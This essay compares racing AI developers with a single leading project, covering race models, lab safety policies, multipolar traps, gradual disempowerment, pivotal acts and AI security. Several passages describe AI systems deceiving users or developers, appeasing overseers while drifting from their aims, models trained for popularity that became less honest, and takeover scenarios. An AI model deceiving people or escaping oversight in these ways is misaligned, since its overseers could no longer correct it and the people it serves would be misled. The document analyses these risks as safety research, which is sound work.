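These figures are illustrative, not forecasts. Gan took the 75% chance of catastrophe from a worked example by a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three companies would spend half their compute on capability. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% rather than 75%, racing adds 21 percentage points to the risk compared with a common rule, down from 69.

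The sensitivity of the prize to timing, κ, matters as much as the number of companies. If κ is halved, three companies run a 49% chance of catastrophe, slightly less than two companies at the original κ. κ could be smaller if customers switched easily to a better model that came later, since arriving first would then be worth less. Merging companies and reducing the advantage of being first are therefore both ways to slow the race.

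Spending more on safety helps less if developers also spend more on capability research. In Gan's model, raising every company's safety spending from 5% to 25% of compute lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 54%, because the companies also raise capability research to 75%. They get this compute by serving customers less, which doesn't lower their payoffs because the model leaves out customers' payments. Real developers depend on that revenue, so the shift would be expensive for them.

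### Rivals who can see each other slow down

Most of these models have companies choose a speed or safety level once, so a company can't respond to a rival's restraint by holding back too. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can pause and resume development at any time. A safety threshold rises steadily, and the companies face a shared risk of disaster whenever the more advanced one is above it. Pacing means deliberately developing below maximum speed, which in this model means staying level with the threshold.

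Suppose two equally advanced companies would see their profits grow by 40% a year if both raced, and that safety advances at half of full speed. If both instead slowed to the pace of safety, they would give up 20 percentage points of growth a year, so pacing is the better joint choice only if racing carries an effective disaster risk of at least 20% a year. At low risk both companies race. At intermediate risk they may both race or both pace, depending on what each expects of the other. At high risk racing cannot be sustained.

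Pacing is harder to sustain if companies keep new capabilities hidden until release, because a company can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Seeing a rival's capabilities has a different effect in *Racing to the Precipice*, where teams learn how close they are but have no later chance to respond.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a companion model in which stopping is permanent. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond a certain level of technology, because a company that stops there knows its rival will then prefer to stop too. The companies may race until disaster strikes if each is slow to learn that the other has stopped, or if each doubts that the other is rational enough to stop. But faster monitoring can also undermine an outcome in which both would have stopped at once, because each company loses less by waiting for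 the other to stop first.

Greater danger can encourage racing. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a higher risk of catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which rivals race, even though the expected result is a loss. In this model, the winner takes almost the entire prize and a follower expects to be ruined anyway. By contrast, both companies in Fudenberg and Koh's models keep earning profits if they stop, so each has something to lose. Whether shared danger slows a race therefore depends largely on how well each side expects to do in second place. Second place may be acceptable to a company that can still sell its products, but not to a government that expects its rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

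### How competition can raise safety

Spending on safety can win customers, an effect the race models leave out. A business that lets an AI agent handle its accounts wants one that doesn't delete or leak records, and if it has several suppliers, it can leave a careless one. A company's reputation also suffers when its model causes an incident, and its rivals gain. A single developer would have less reason to fear losing customers, since they would have nowhere else to go.

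Several developers can also check each other. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of tests each had run on the other's models. A company has both the motive and the staff to find flaws that a rival would prefer to overlook.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made this kind of competition part of the company's strategy. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "race to the top", in which a company shows that it can build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that others compete on safety as well. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, without waiting for other companies. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). The sequence fits a race to the top, though OpenAI may have had other reasons.

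Competition gives companies the strongest incentive to prevent failures that customers can see. A buyer notices an unreliable agent, but can't easily tell whether a model would resist its overseers once it became much more capable, and wouldn't bear most of the damage if it did. A company could therefore improve everyday reliability while neglecting research on the worst risks. Amodei, who has a commercial interest in Anthropic's reputation for safety, writes in an essay that he no longer thinks investing in risk prevention is enough, and proposes a three-step plan for slowing frontier AI development.

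Models differ on how much one company's caution makes its rivals more cautious. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one company credibly commits to slowing down, its rivals should slow down too. In Gan's model, if one of three companies nearly stops capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35% of compute. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, and this drop is about a quarter of what a common rule would achieve.

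### What companies did in 2025 and 2026

Some AI companies' safety policies let them change their safety requirements in response to a rival's behaviour. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. In its 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic wrote that it might lower its required safeguards in a similar situation, because its own contribution to the risk would then be small.

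The same reasoning makes extra teams dangerous in *Racing to the Precipice*, where each developer also counts only the risk it adds. One very careless developer can trigger such a clause, and a larger field is more likely to include such a developer. But these clauses apply when another developer lacks safeguards, so a company could not invoke one just because it had fallen behind. They also cover only what the companies reserved the right to do, which may differ from what they would do.

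OpenAI's training pauses are evidence against models in which evenly matched rivals always race, because OpenAI paused alone while in a close contest with Anthropic. In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results, as Axios reported. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes another pause, from September 20 to October 1, which covered training and evaluation of its most capable models and came after a research model gained limited internet access.

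The pauses were short, however, and a company that finds a flaw in its containment has reason to fix it whatever its rivals do. Losing 11 days matters little when rivals are a few months apart. Neither pause shows whether OpenAI would stop for a year while competitors continued, which is closer to the decision companies face in the models.

The industry's voluntary commitments have mostly not limited the speed of AI development. On September 29, 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls, outside audits and oversight by independent board committees. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies develop AI, so each still has as much to gain from speeding up as before.

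People inside the companies describe competitive pressure much like that in the models. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which states that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of frontier AI development. The signatories include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer.

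The statement is good evidence of what these people believe, but it also suits their employers. Blaming competition excuses a company for not slowing down alone, and Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention could mainly protect established firms. Bueno de Mesquita's less cynical explanation is that a company can sincerely want a rule for everyone because it would remove the pressure to sacrifice safety. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, answered "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

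These answers suggest a problem of trust like the one in *Racing to Ruin*, where companies would rather stop together but fear stopping alone. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the July statement for a related reason, to help establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed. He also urged companies to start designing ways to slow down before the government gets involved.

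## What competition does once AI is widely deployed

The race models concern companies deciding how carefully to build AI. A different problem could remain even if they all build it well. Suppose anyone can buy capable AI systems that do what their users ask. Firms and governments would compete in using them, and each could have good reason to hand over more work and decisions to AI, until people had little say over where the economy or the state was heading. This could happen without anyone planning it or the AI systems conspiring.

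This would be a multipolar trap, in which competition pushes every actor towards an outcome that all of them like less. In *Meditations on Moloch*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2014) describes competitors who all pursue one thing, such as profit. One of them finds that it can get more of that thing by sacrificing some other value, and the rest must follow or lose. Eventually everyone has given up the value and nobody is ahead. *Notes From Moloch*, a commentary on the essay, lists overfishing as an example.

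Alexander names spare resources, physical limits and coordination among the things that restrain multipolar traps, and expects technology to weaken all of them. For instance, human managers can't work around the clock, so firms don't face pressure to match rivals who do this, but they could once managers are AIs.

### Two firms and their customers

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models a trap of this kind. Firms in one market choose how many workers to replace with AI. A firm that replaces workers keeps all the savings in wages, but those workers were also customers, and all the firms share the loss of their spending equally.

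Suppose there are two firms. Replacing its staff saves a firm 7 and destroys 8 of customer spending, of which each firm loses 4. Their profits then change as follows:

| | B keeps its staff | B replaces its staff |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its staff** | A 0, B 0 | A −4, B +3 |
| **A replaces its staff** | A +3, B −4 | A −1, B −1 |

Whatever B does, A is better off by 3 if it replaces its staff, and the same is true for B. Both therefore replace their staff and end up poorer than when they started. Knowing exactly what will happen doesn't help, because each firm's best choice stays the same. A promise to hold back doesn't help either, since each firm would gain 3 by breaking it.

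More competitors make the trap worse, because each firm bears a smaller share of the damage it does. In a fuller version of the model, each further task is harder to automate, so firms replace only some of their workers. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustration, AI does a task for 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income in the market, and laid-off workers recover 30% of their lost pay. With very many firms, each automates twice as much as would be best for their joint profits. By the same formula, two firms would each automate one and a half times as much as would be best.

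A universal basic income would not change these choices, because it doesn't alter what a firm gains by replacing one more worker. A tax on automation equal to the loss that falls on other firms would change them. In the two-firm example, the tax would be 4, so a firm that replaced its staff would lose 1 (7 − 4 − 4 = −1).

*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* argues that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume completely selfish actors, and that niceness could win if they were 95% selfish instead. That much goodwill isn't enough in this model. A firm gains 3 by replacing staff and its rival loses 4, so a firm would hold back only if it cared about its rival's losses at least three-quarters as much as its own. Mild goodwill might do more among firms that deal with each other for years, but firms in the model choose only once.

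The same arithmetic applies to handing decisions to AI. Suppose a firm gains 7 when its AI sets prices, hires and signs contracts without a manager's approval, and this causes 8 in harm because fewer people can notice and correct what the market as a whole is doing. Each firm stops requiring approval, although both would prefer that neither did.

Individual workers can face similar pressure. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) models a person's payoff as their output minus a penalty for falling below the average. If the average is 10 and the penalty is half the shortfall, someone who works with less AI and produces 8 has a payoff of 7. Once everyone relies on AI equally, nobody is penalized, but the penalty still deters anyone from cutting back.

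### Production without people

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) follows this process to its end in a story about a "production web". Companies adopt software that manages staff better than people do, and those that don't adopt it fall behind. The most automated companies begin to trade mainly with each other, faster than banks and regulators can follow. They sell people plenty of cheap goods, so nobody can prove harm in court. Board members no longer know whether the companies serve humanity or merely appease it. By the time people agree that something is wrong, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies gradually use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need.

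In one version of Critch's story, engineers lose their jobs before managers, and in another, the banks automate too. The ending is the same because competitive pressure drives the process whoever carries out each step. Critch calls this a "robust agent-agnostic process" and compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and it hardly matters who is in front. Fixing or shutting down one company's AI would therefore achieve little. Critch also wants to reduce the competitive pressure itself.

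Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied that the story depends on ordinary misalignment. If a company's AI served its shareholders, they would still receive the profits, however automated the company was. Christiano considers an AI that keeps the board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the board wants a textbook case of the problem that alignment research tries to solve. Critch answered that the board would ask for this. Regular meetings slow the company down, so although each board wishes the others would keep their meetings, it tells its own AI to stop checking in, even if the AI warns against it.

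Christiano and Critch also disagreed about how much it costs to look after people. Suppose most of the world reinvests 99% of its income, while one group reinvests 95% and spends the rest on human needs. Christiano estimated that the group's share of the world would only halve while the economy grew 10,000-fold. If growth is proportional to reinvestment, the group would lose only about a third of its share. Critch feared that ruthless companies would gain share much faster early on, because others who wanted influence would copy them or invest in them. Christiano asked why the ruthless companies would be ahead to begin with. Critch gave the example of fully automated companies, but this is only a partial answer, since companies that look after people can automate too.

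Another participant argued that a few governments could step in. The United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced over $40 trillion of the world's $130 trillion of output at the time, and China over $14 trillion. These powers already regulate companies for much weaker reasons than human extinction, and honest AI advisers would warn them. Critch was not persuaded. He estimated at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology this century until humanity died out, and at most about a 3% chance of a unipolar world takeover.

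Christiano's objection is strong against the end of Critch's story, because AI systems that served anybody would protect the air their users breathe. It is weaker against the earlier steps, in which boards knowingly give up oversight to keep up with competitors, as the firms in the two-firm example do. A reviewer of the essay questioned those steps for different reasons, arguing that large firms can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers may resist automation.

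### Copying the winning strategy

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) gives a more general reason to think that competition need not take influence away from people. Suppose misaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources, and people control the other 99% and have equally capable AI. If the people are divided into 99 equal groups, each group has the same resources as the misaligned AI and can copy whatever it does to gain influence. By symmetry, people should end up with about 99% of the influence. The strategy-stealing assumption is that such copying is always possible.

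It could fail if people care less about the distant future than the misaligned AI does, or hand it their resources because doing so seems like a good idea at the time. Wei Dai, a commenter on the essay, added that an AI that defers to its users will also respect their mistakes, and may be unable to follow a strategy they can't understand. Christiano replied that users don't need to understand the strategy, because they can ask the AI to gather resources and keep the users in control of the results.

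The strategy-stealing assumption is about shares, however, and a trap can shrink the total being shared. In the two-firm example, each firm copies the other perfectly and keeps half the market, yet both lose 1. Strategy-stealing could stop AI systems from displacing people and still leave people worse off than if they had all shown restraint.

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety thinks competition would also change the AI systems themselves. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argues that evolution needs only variation, traits that pass to the next generation, and differences in how well the variants spread. AI systems meet all three conditions, since developers make many versions, build new ones from old ones and drop those that customers don't choose. Hendrycks expects this to favour systems that are good at gaining influence, including by deception, over those that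 are best for people.

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested a small part of this idea. Two small open-weight models wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, and another AI model, playing audience members, chose between pairs of messages. El and Zou trained the two models on the winning messages, then checked their new messages for five kinds of harm, such as misrepresenting a product.

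Harm became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and harm, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. Disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8% in one model's social media posts and fell from 7.8% to 5.5% in the other's. In sales, the first model won only slightly more often after training but misrepresented products more, so the deception can't have helped it much. Most of the rates were low, and the developers could measure the change and correct it. The experiment shows that training for popularity can make a model less honest, but it doesn't show that people lose control of the model.

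### The economy, culture and the state

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument from firms to society as a whole. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people in order to work. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always applied. If AI replaces people, it weakens both their control over these systems and the systems' need for them.

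In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of output and pay for work about 60%. If AI did the work, most people would lose the income that lets them spend, and firms would have less reason to make what those people need. People could still be rich in absolute terms. Restrepo (2025) models an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. Wages settle at the cost of the computing power that could replace a worker, while output keeps growing with compute, so labour's share of income falls towards zero. Kulveit and colleagues call a loss of influence amid prosperity "relative disempowerment". In the worse case, which they call absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and many can't meet basic needs. *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* warns that most economic models of this future are misleading because they assume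 that the basic structure of the economy won't change.

Culture has also depended on people. A harmful ideology could do only so much damage, because a community it ruined would stop spreading it. AI systems that write, spread and consume culture would remove that limit. An early, mild example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered later training data, and models from other companies now adopt the personality after a few lines of prompting.

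States need their citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and Kulveit and colleagues see this as one reason governments built schools and extended the vote. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens. Voters could try to protect their position, but companies that profited from replacing people would have more and more money to influence both voters and governments.

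Markets have been competitive for centuries while people have become much better off. Kulveit and colleagues argue that earlier machines took over narrow tasks, and people moved on to work that still needed them. The historical record can't show whether competition would still benefit people if their labour were no longer needed, because every economy so far has needed it.

Property law may protect people who have no work to sell, since shareholders receive profits whether or not they work. One commenter on the paper argued that AI-run firms would also want to keep property rights, for protection from each other. But many people own little, and a government that no longer needed them could change property law. Regulation also currently favors AI over human workers, because employers must pay payroll taxes and meet safety standards for people, with few equivalents for AI.

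*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether handing over decisions to AI is bad at all, since people are often selfish and closed-minded, and aligned AI might decide better and give them more effective control. The essay rates gradual disempowerment as about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment, and suggests dealing with problems as they appear. That works only while people can still change course, and the main risk described in the gradual disempowerment paper is that they will slowly lose that ability. The loss may also be hard to see at first because, as *Who's in Charge?* (2026) points out, people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone.

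*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) observes that these scenarios usually assume uninterrupted AI progress. If progress stalled while economies and armies still needed many people, those people would keep much of their bargaining power.

### Would a single leader escape the trap?

A monopolist avoids the trap in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model because it bears the whole loss of spending in its market. In the two-firm example, a single firm would save 7 and lose 8, so it would keep its staff to protect its profits. With the values in the fuller illustration, however, a monopolist would still automate half as much as firms in a very crowded market. It would also ignore the losses of other industries where its former workers used to spend money. Accounting for all these losses would require a single owner of the whole economy or government regulation.

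A dominant state is in a better position than a dominant company to limit the effects of competition. In one version of Critch's story, some countries relax their rules to attract automated companies, and stricter countries have to follow or decline. A state without comparable rivals could tax automation, or require human approval for important decisions, with less fear of losing business to other countries. It would have to actually adopt such policies, though, because its companies would still be competing with each other.

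Competition could also continue inside the leading organisation. Alexander's essay considers an argument for monarchy, that a king has already won every contest and so is free from the incentives that trap everyone else. A reader objected that kings depend on generals and officials, and must constantly compete to avoid being replaced. Teams in a leading AI project would compete for chips and promotion, and a manager who let AI act without approval would often deliver results sooner. The project's head could forbid this with a single order, which is easier than getting rival organisations to agree. Enforcing the order would require knowing what thousands of teams were doing, and the head would probably rely on AI to find out. Replacing the officials and soldiers with AI would end their rivalries, but the leader would then have less reason to serve people, because their cooperation would no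 longer be needed.

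## The case that one leading actor makes the transition safer

A single leader could be safer than several rivals, though it might still face competition inside its own organisation. With nobody close behind, it could slow down without losing its lead. A powerful enough leader could end arms races and stop reckless developers, and one set of dangerous models should be easier to guard than several. Some of these benefits require only a comfortable lead, while others require a monopoly within one country or authority over the whole world.

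### Spending a lead on safety

In many race models, developers cut the most corners when a rival is close. A developer eight months ahead of everyone else could spend six months testing its systems and still be first. Forethought thinks a pause would be especially valuable between human-level AI and superintelligence, when AI first becomes able to cause an existential catastrophe. A country might reduce racing by speeding up early, because a larger lead gives it more time to pause later.

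This argument holds even if rivals keep working, as long as they are far enough behind. But the leader has to be ahead of foreign rivals as well as domestic ones, and a follower can erase the lead by stealing the leader's model. The leader also has to want to spend the extra time on safety rather than on selling products or gaining power.

Anthropic's willingness to slow down depends partly on its lead. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company used to promise a pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that if one company stops while others continue, developers with weak safeguards will set the pace. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy* reports that Anthropic would now consider a delay if it had a "significant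 lead", or if there were strong evidence that all developers of highly capable models had robust safeguards.

Anthropic and OpenAI are about level in late 2026, so neither has such a lead. "Would consider" is also a weak commitment, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is voluntary. The company revised it four more times between February and July.

### Arms races and other collective problems

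Some dangers exist as long as there are rivals, however far behind they are. Bostrom lists four coordination problems that a good singleton would solve but many independent powers might never solve. Arms races are the most familiar. They are expensive even when no war follows, and negotiation rarely ends them. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, notes that the superpowers had 70,000 nuclear warheads at the peak of the Cold War. Scrapping most of them would have made the world safer and saved more than $10 trillion, but decades of effort led only to limited disarmament.

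Bostrom's other examples are more speculative. In Robin Hanson's model, competing space colonists burn up the resources they are racing to claim. The first state or small elite to reach superintelligence could take enormous wealth for itself and harm everyone else. Evolutionary competition could also lead to a terrible world, but a singleton could prevent this by changing which traits help their owners spread. That would address the selection pressure on AI systems that Hendrycks fears.

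A comfortable lead solves none of these problems. Even if the United States were a year ahead, China would still have reason to arm itself and might take more risks to catch up. A monopoly within one country wouldn't help either, since the rivals are mostly other countries.

Bostrom's point about inequality also gives little support to a race for dominance. He argues that a singleton formed before anyone had a decisive advantage could share the benefits more fairly than one created by the winner of such a race. He adds that a singleton could be expensive to run because it might need extra layers of bureaucracy, and that trying to impose one by force on other strong powers would itself be dangerous.

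### The urn of inventions

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are mixed or moderately harmful ones, and a black ball is one that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity hasn't drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and it cannot put a ball back.

Nuclear weapons require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. If anyone could have built a bomb from a battery, a piece of metal and some glass, nuclear weapons could have been what Bostrom calls a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Governments could have banned research in nuclear physics, but students, spies and foreign scientists would soon have spread or rediscovered the secret. Bostrom thinks it plausible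 that more than one person in a million (over 8,000 people today) would use such a weapon whatever the punishment.

Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade, or something equally bad. In the default condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing serious crimes, and they don't reliably cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People and governments also have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

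Bostrom describes four ways in which a technology could have this effect. He gives a race to superintelligence as a real-world example of the second. The other AI examples in this table are extensions of his categories:

| What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | A version with AI | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass destruction becomes easy for individuals | Home-made nuclear bombs | A downloadable model that helps anyone design a pandemic virus | Very effective policing in every country |
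| Powerful actors gain from a destructive act | A nuclear first strike that prevents retaliation | A developer launches unsafe superintelligence before a rival can | Strong global governance |
| Many small harms add up | Much more severe global warming | Firms each give up human oversight to keep up | Strong global governance, sometimes with policing |
| Everyone misjudges the risk | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Experts wrongly agree that a system is safe | More caution by whoever gets there first |

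One authority would help most with the middle two, where the actors can see the danger but have reason to go ahead anyway. It would help with the first by making sure no country neglected its policing. It would do little about an honest mistake, which a singleton could make as easily as anyone.

Bostrom writes that strong multilateral institutions could have enough power to serve as the authority, as could one superpower so dominant that it could impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. Such a superpower would have a decisive strategic advantage but wouldn't have to run the world from day to day. Some dangers may take even less power to prevent. To keep people from making dangerous viruses, Bostrom suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies could sell DNA synthesis as a service, so that customers don't own the machines. The equivalent for AI would be a few companies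 that keep their model weights private and watch for misuse, which doesn't require a single leader.

Bostrom also argues for building this capacity before a black ball appears. States can take decades to negotiate an agreement, and a surveillance system takes years to build, but a dangerous discovery might spread in days. In his most extreme example, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI scans the recordings for signs of an attack. At $140 a year per person, this would cost less than 1% of world output.

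A government with such a system could also use it to crush all opposition. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a critical essay, says Bostrom openly advocates worldwide surveillance, but his claim is more limited. He calls the vulnerable world hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He sees the possibility that it is true as a reason to strengthen policing and global governance, but doesn't judge whether that reason outweighs the risks.

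### Stopping other developers by force

Some AI safety researchers think the first developer of safe AGI may itself have to protect the world through a "pivotal act", an action that decisively improves humanity's long-term prospects. In the most debated version, the developer uses its AGI to stop everyone else from building an unsafe one.

*"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (Critch, 2022) sets out the reasoning in three steps. AGI could cause human extinction unless its developers align it extremely carefully. If the first group to build a safe AGI lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI. The first group should therefore use its AGI to destroy the other projects' hardware. Critch broadly accepts the first two steps but rejects the third, because the group doesn't have to act alone. Well before it builds AGI, the group will probably develop surprising capabilities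 that it can demonstrate to influential outsiders, who can then help to regulate AI.

Critch also thinks that merely planning such an act does harm. A company with such a plan would have to hire people willing to sabotage competitors, and other organisations would stop trusting it. As it grew, its employees would begin to suspect each other of disloyalty to the plan. Once they had a powerful system, they would feel pressure to use it before rivals could defend themselves. Those rivals, fearing for their property and even their safety, would race harder and take more risks. Carrying out the act would also mean trusting an AGI to invade other people's property, when the AGI might be deceiving its developers.

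Critch thinks humanity should be able to disable hardware to stop dangerous AI in an emergency, but that AGI developers shouldn't be the ones planning to do it. His follow-up essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, suggests that many states and companies could each contribute part of a protective system. For example, they could secure the internet and install devices that use electromagnetic pulses to disable computers running rogue AI.

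The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose own example of a pivotal act is to "burn all GPUs" (the chips that train AI), replied by asking who would control the pulse devices. Someone would have to monitor every computer in the world and deal with countries that refused to take part. Yudkowsky said he chose a frightening example to be frank about what stopping AGI everywhere would require. Critch agrees that an AI powerful enough to do this would be too powerful to be safe through weakness alone.

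Yudkowsky's questions weaken the contrast between an act and a process, because something has to be able to overrule a country that wants to leave, however many organisations build the system. A shared process would still alarm rivals less while it was under way, and no single company would hold the power at the end.

One commenter on Critch's earlier essay pointed out that calling something the UN's job achieves nothing if nobody can persuade the UN to care. Another, responding to the follow-up, expected careful projects to be slower than careless ones, so each extra step would leave them less time to act. The argument for a pivotal act is therefore strongest if AGI will soon lead to disaster by default and governments won't respond in time.

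A safe leader might be able to protect the world without stopping the other projects. A different commenter suggested that it could use its AI to develop vaccines, deter attacks and broker agreements, while its commercial success extended its lead. The commenter conceded that being careful might let less cautious projects overtake it. Defending the world this way would require a comfortable and lasting lead. A forcible pivotal act would require a decisive strategic advantage, and preventing anyone from ever trying again would require something close to a singleton.

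### One Western project and racing

A national monopoly concentrates power more than a comfortable lead does, but less than a singleton. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, Davidson and Hadshar ask whether it would be good to merge all Western AGI projects or shut down all but the leading one. By "Western" they mostly mean American, and they count AGI development as centralised if only one project does pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model.

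A single project would reduce racing within the West, but perhaps not by much. Its own teams would still compete, and the government could instead limit racing between several companies by regulating them. A monopoly would also lose the safety benefits that competition can bring. A single project should therefore be compared with several well-regulated companies, if the government can regulate them well.

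Merging American AI projects could either ease or worsen the race with China. Pooling the companies' chips should speed up the merged project and increase its lead, allowing a longer pause. But China might respond by merging its own projects, perhaps faster, or try to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan. The American project could also lose time to bureaucracy and come up with fewer new ideas. Even with a larger lead, its leaders might find it harder to pause if they had justified the merger as a way to beat China.

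A commenter on the analysis thought centralisation's most important effect would be to slow AI progress massively, giving safety researchers more time. Others disagreed about the historical precedents. The Manhattan Project was centralised and fast, although hardly anyone in the West had been working on a bomb before. Fusion research slowed after funding became concentrated on one reactor design, but better materials and electronics may explain much of its recent revival. Davidson called the preference for a slowdown reasonable but said he would rather slow AI in a targeted way than through general inefficiency.

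Another commenter applied Bostrom's urn to the AGI projects themselves. Each project is a draw that might produce a misaligned system, so more projects mean more danger even if nobody races. If each had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others, the total risk would be 5% with one project, 14% with three and 26% with six. This assumes that one bad system does more harm than good systems can prevent, which the commenter thinks is true because people are easy to kill and threaten, and attackers often succeed.

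Davidson replied that one good project might instead save the rest, by sharing a way to align AI or by producing convincing evidence that ordinary training creates systems that seek power. He would rather have five projects, two of which had solved alignment, than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it. The commenter doubted that companies would hand valuable methods to competitors. Davidson expected his argument to hold for the next few years, but thought it could easily reverse once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world.

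### Guarding dangerous models

Every project that builds a dangerous model has to keep thieves from copying the weights and running the model without safeguards. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on each, and probably better access to government protection.

The commenter who wrote about the urn also gave an example in which spies have a 50% chance of stealing a single project's model. With three projects, they have to divide their effort, and their chance against each falls to 33%. The chance that at least one theft succeeds is then 1 − 0.67³, or 70%. Each project's risk would have to fall to about 21% for the total to return to 50%. Companies also differ in how much they care about security, and thieves can target the least secure. But the example assumes that all three models are equally capable, and the least protected company may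 not have the best model.

Davidson and Hadshar agree that one project would probably be more secure, but they think the question is whether several projects could be secure enough. They expect the US government could protect two to five projects at one of the two highest levels used to grade AI security. A single project might also attract earlier and more serious attacks, since creating it would show China how much the United States cared about AGI. It might have more people to bribe or trick too, for example if the government replaced three companies of 100 people each with one project of 1,000.

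The history of the atomic bomb supports some of these doubts. The Manhattan Project was a single government programme, yet spies inside it helped the Soviet Union test a bomb in 1949. According to Bostrom, the Soviets would have needed only another year or two without the spies. Centralisation may therefore do more to keep models from criminals and weaker states than from China, which has the skill and motive to keep trying. A few well-protected projects might be enough to stop the criminals and weaker states.

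### How confident are Davidson and Hadshar?

Davidson and Hadshar's best guess is that a single Western project would probably be worse overall, because it would concentrate so much power. They call their analysis a rough research note and are very uncertain about this guess. They are more confident that nobody should be sure centralisation would be good.

They list several things that could prove them wrong. Strong security might be possible for one project but not for several, or the government might be unable to regulate racing companies. China might lack the chips to speed up in response, in which case the American lead would grow. Somebody might design a single project that reliably sold its services widely and couldn't be used for a coup. They have seen no convincing design for one. Centralisation might be inevitable, or only bad versions of the multi-project option might be politically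 achievable.

Another uncertainty is how to weigh the danger of misalignment against that of concentrated power. Davidson and Hadshar put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, lower than many others do, and haven't modelled the trade-off. Someone with a much higher estimate might favour one project, but only if it would reduce the risk of AI takeover. Davidson and Hadshar doubt that it would, mainly because they expect China to speed up. The case for one project therefore depends on China's likely response as much as on the size of the risk.

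They also think that the difference between good and bad versions of each option matters more than the number of projects. For instance, several companies could continue to compete but need a central body's approval to train a much more capable model. That body could then stop an unsafe system without owning all the others. The commenter who made the urn argument considered regulation this extensive to be effectively centralisation. Davidson disagreed, because no single project would have sole control of the technology.

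In 2025 the same commenter asked whether Davidson's views had changed. By then, several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and customers had used them anyway, which weakened the case that competition rewards safety. Davidson agreed but changed his view only slightly, since he didn't expect a typical government-led project to do much better. Other conversations had made him more worried about racing. He still thought two projects were probably better than one, but he also thought two were probably better than six.

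## How misalignment plays out with one developer and with many

With a single leading project, a misaligned AI could arise in only one place, but nobody else would have a system strong enough to expose or resist it. Whether extra developers make an AI takeover more or less likely therefore depends on how their failures combine.

### How the risks add up

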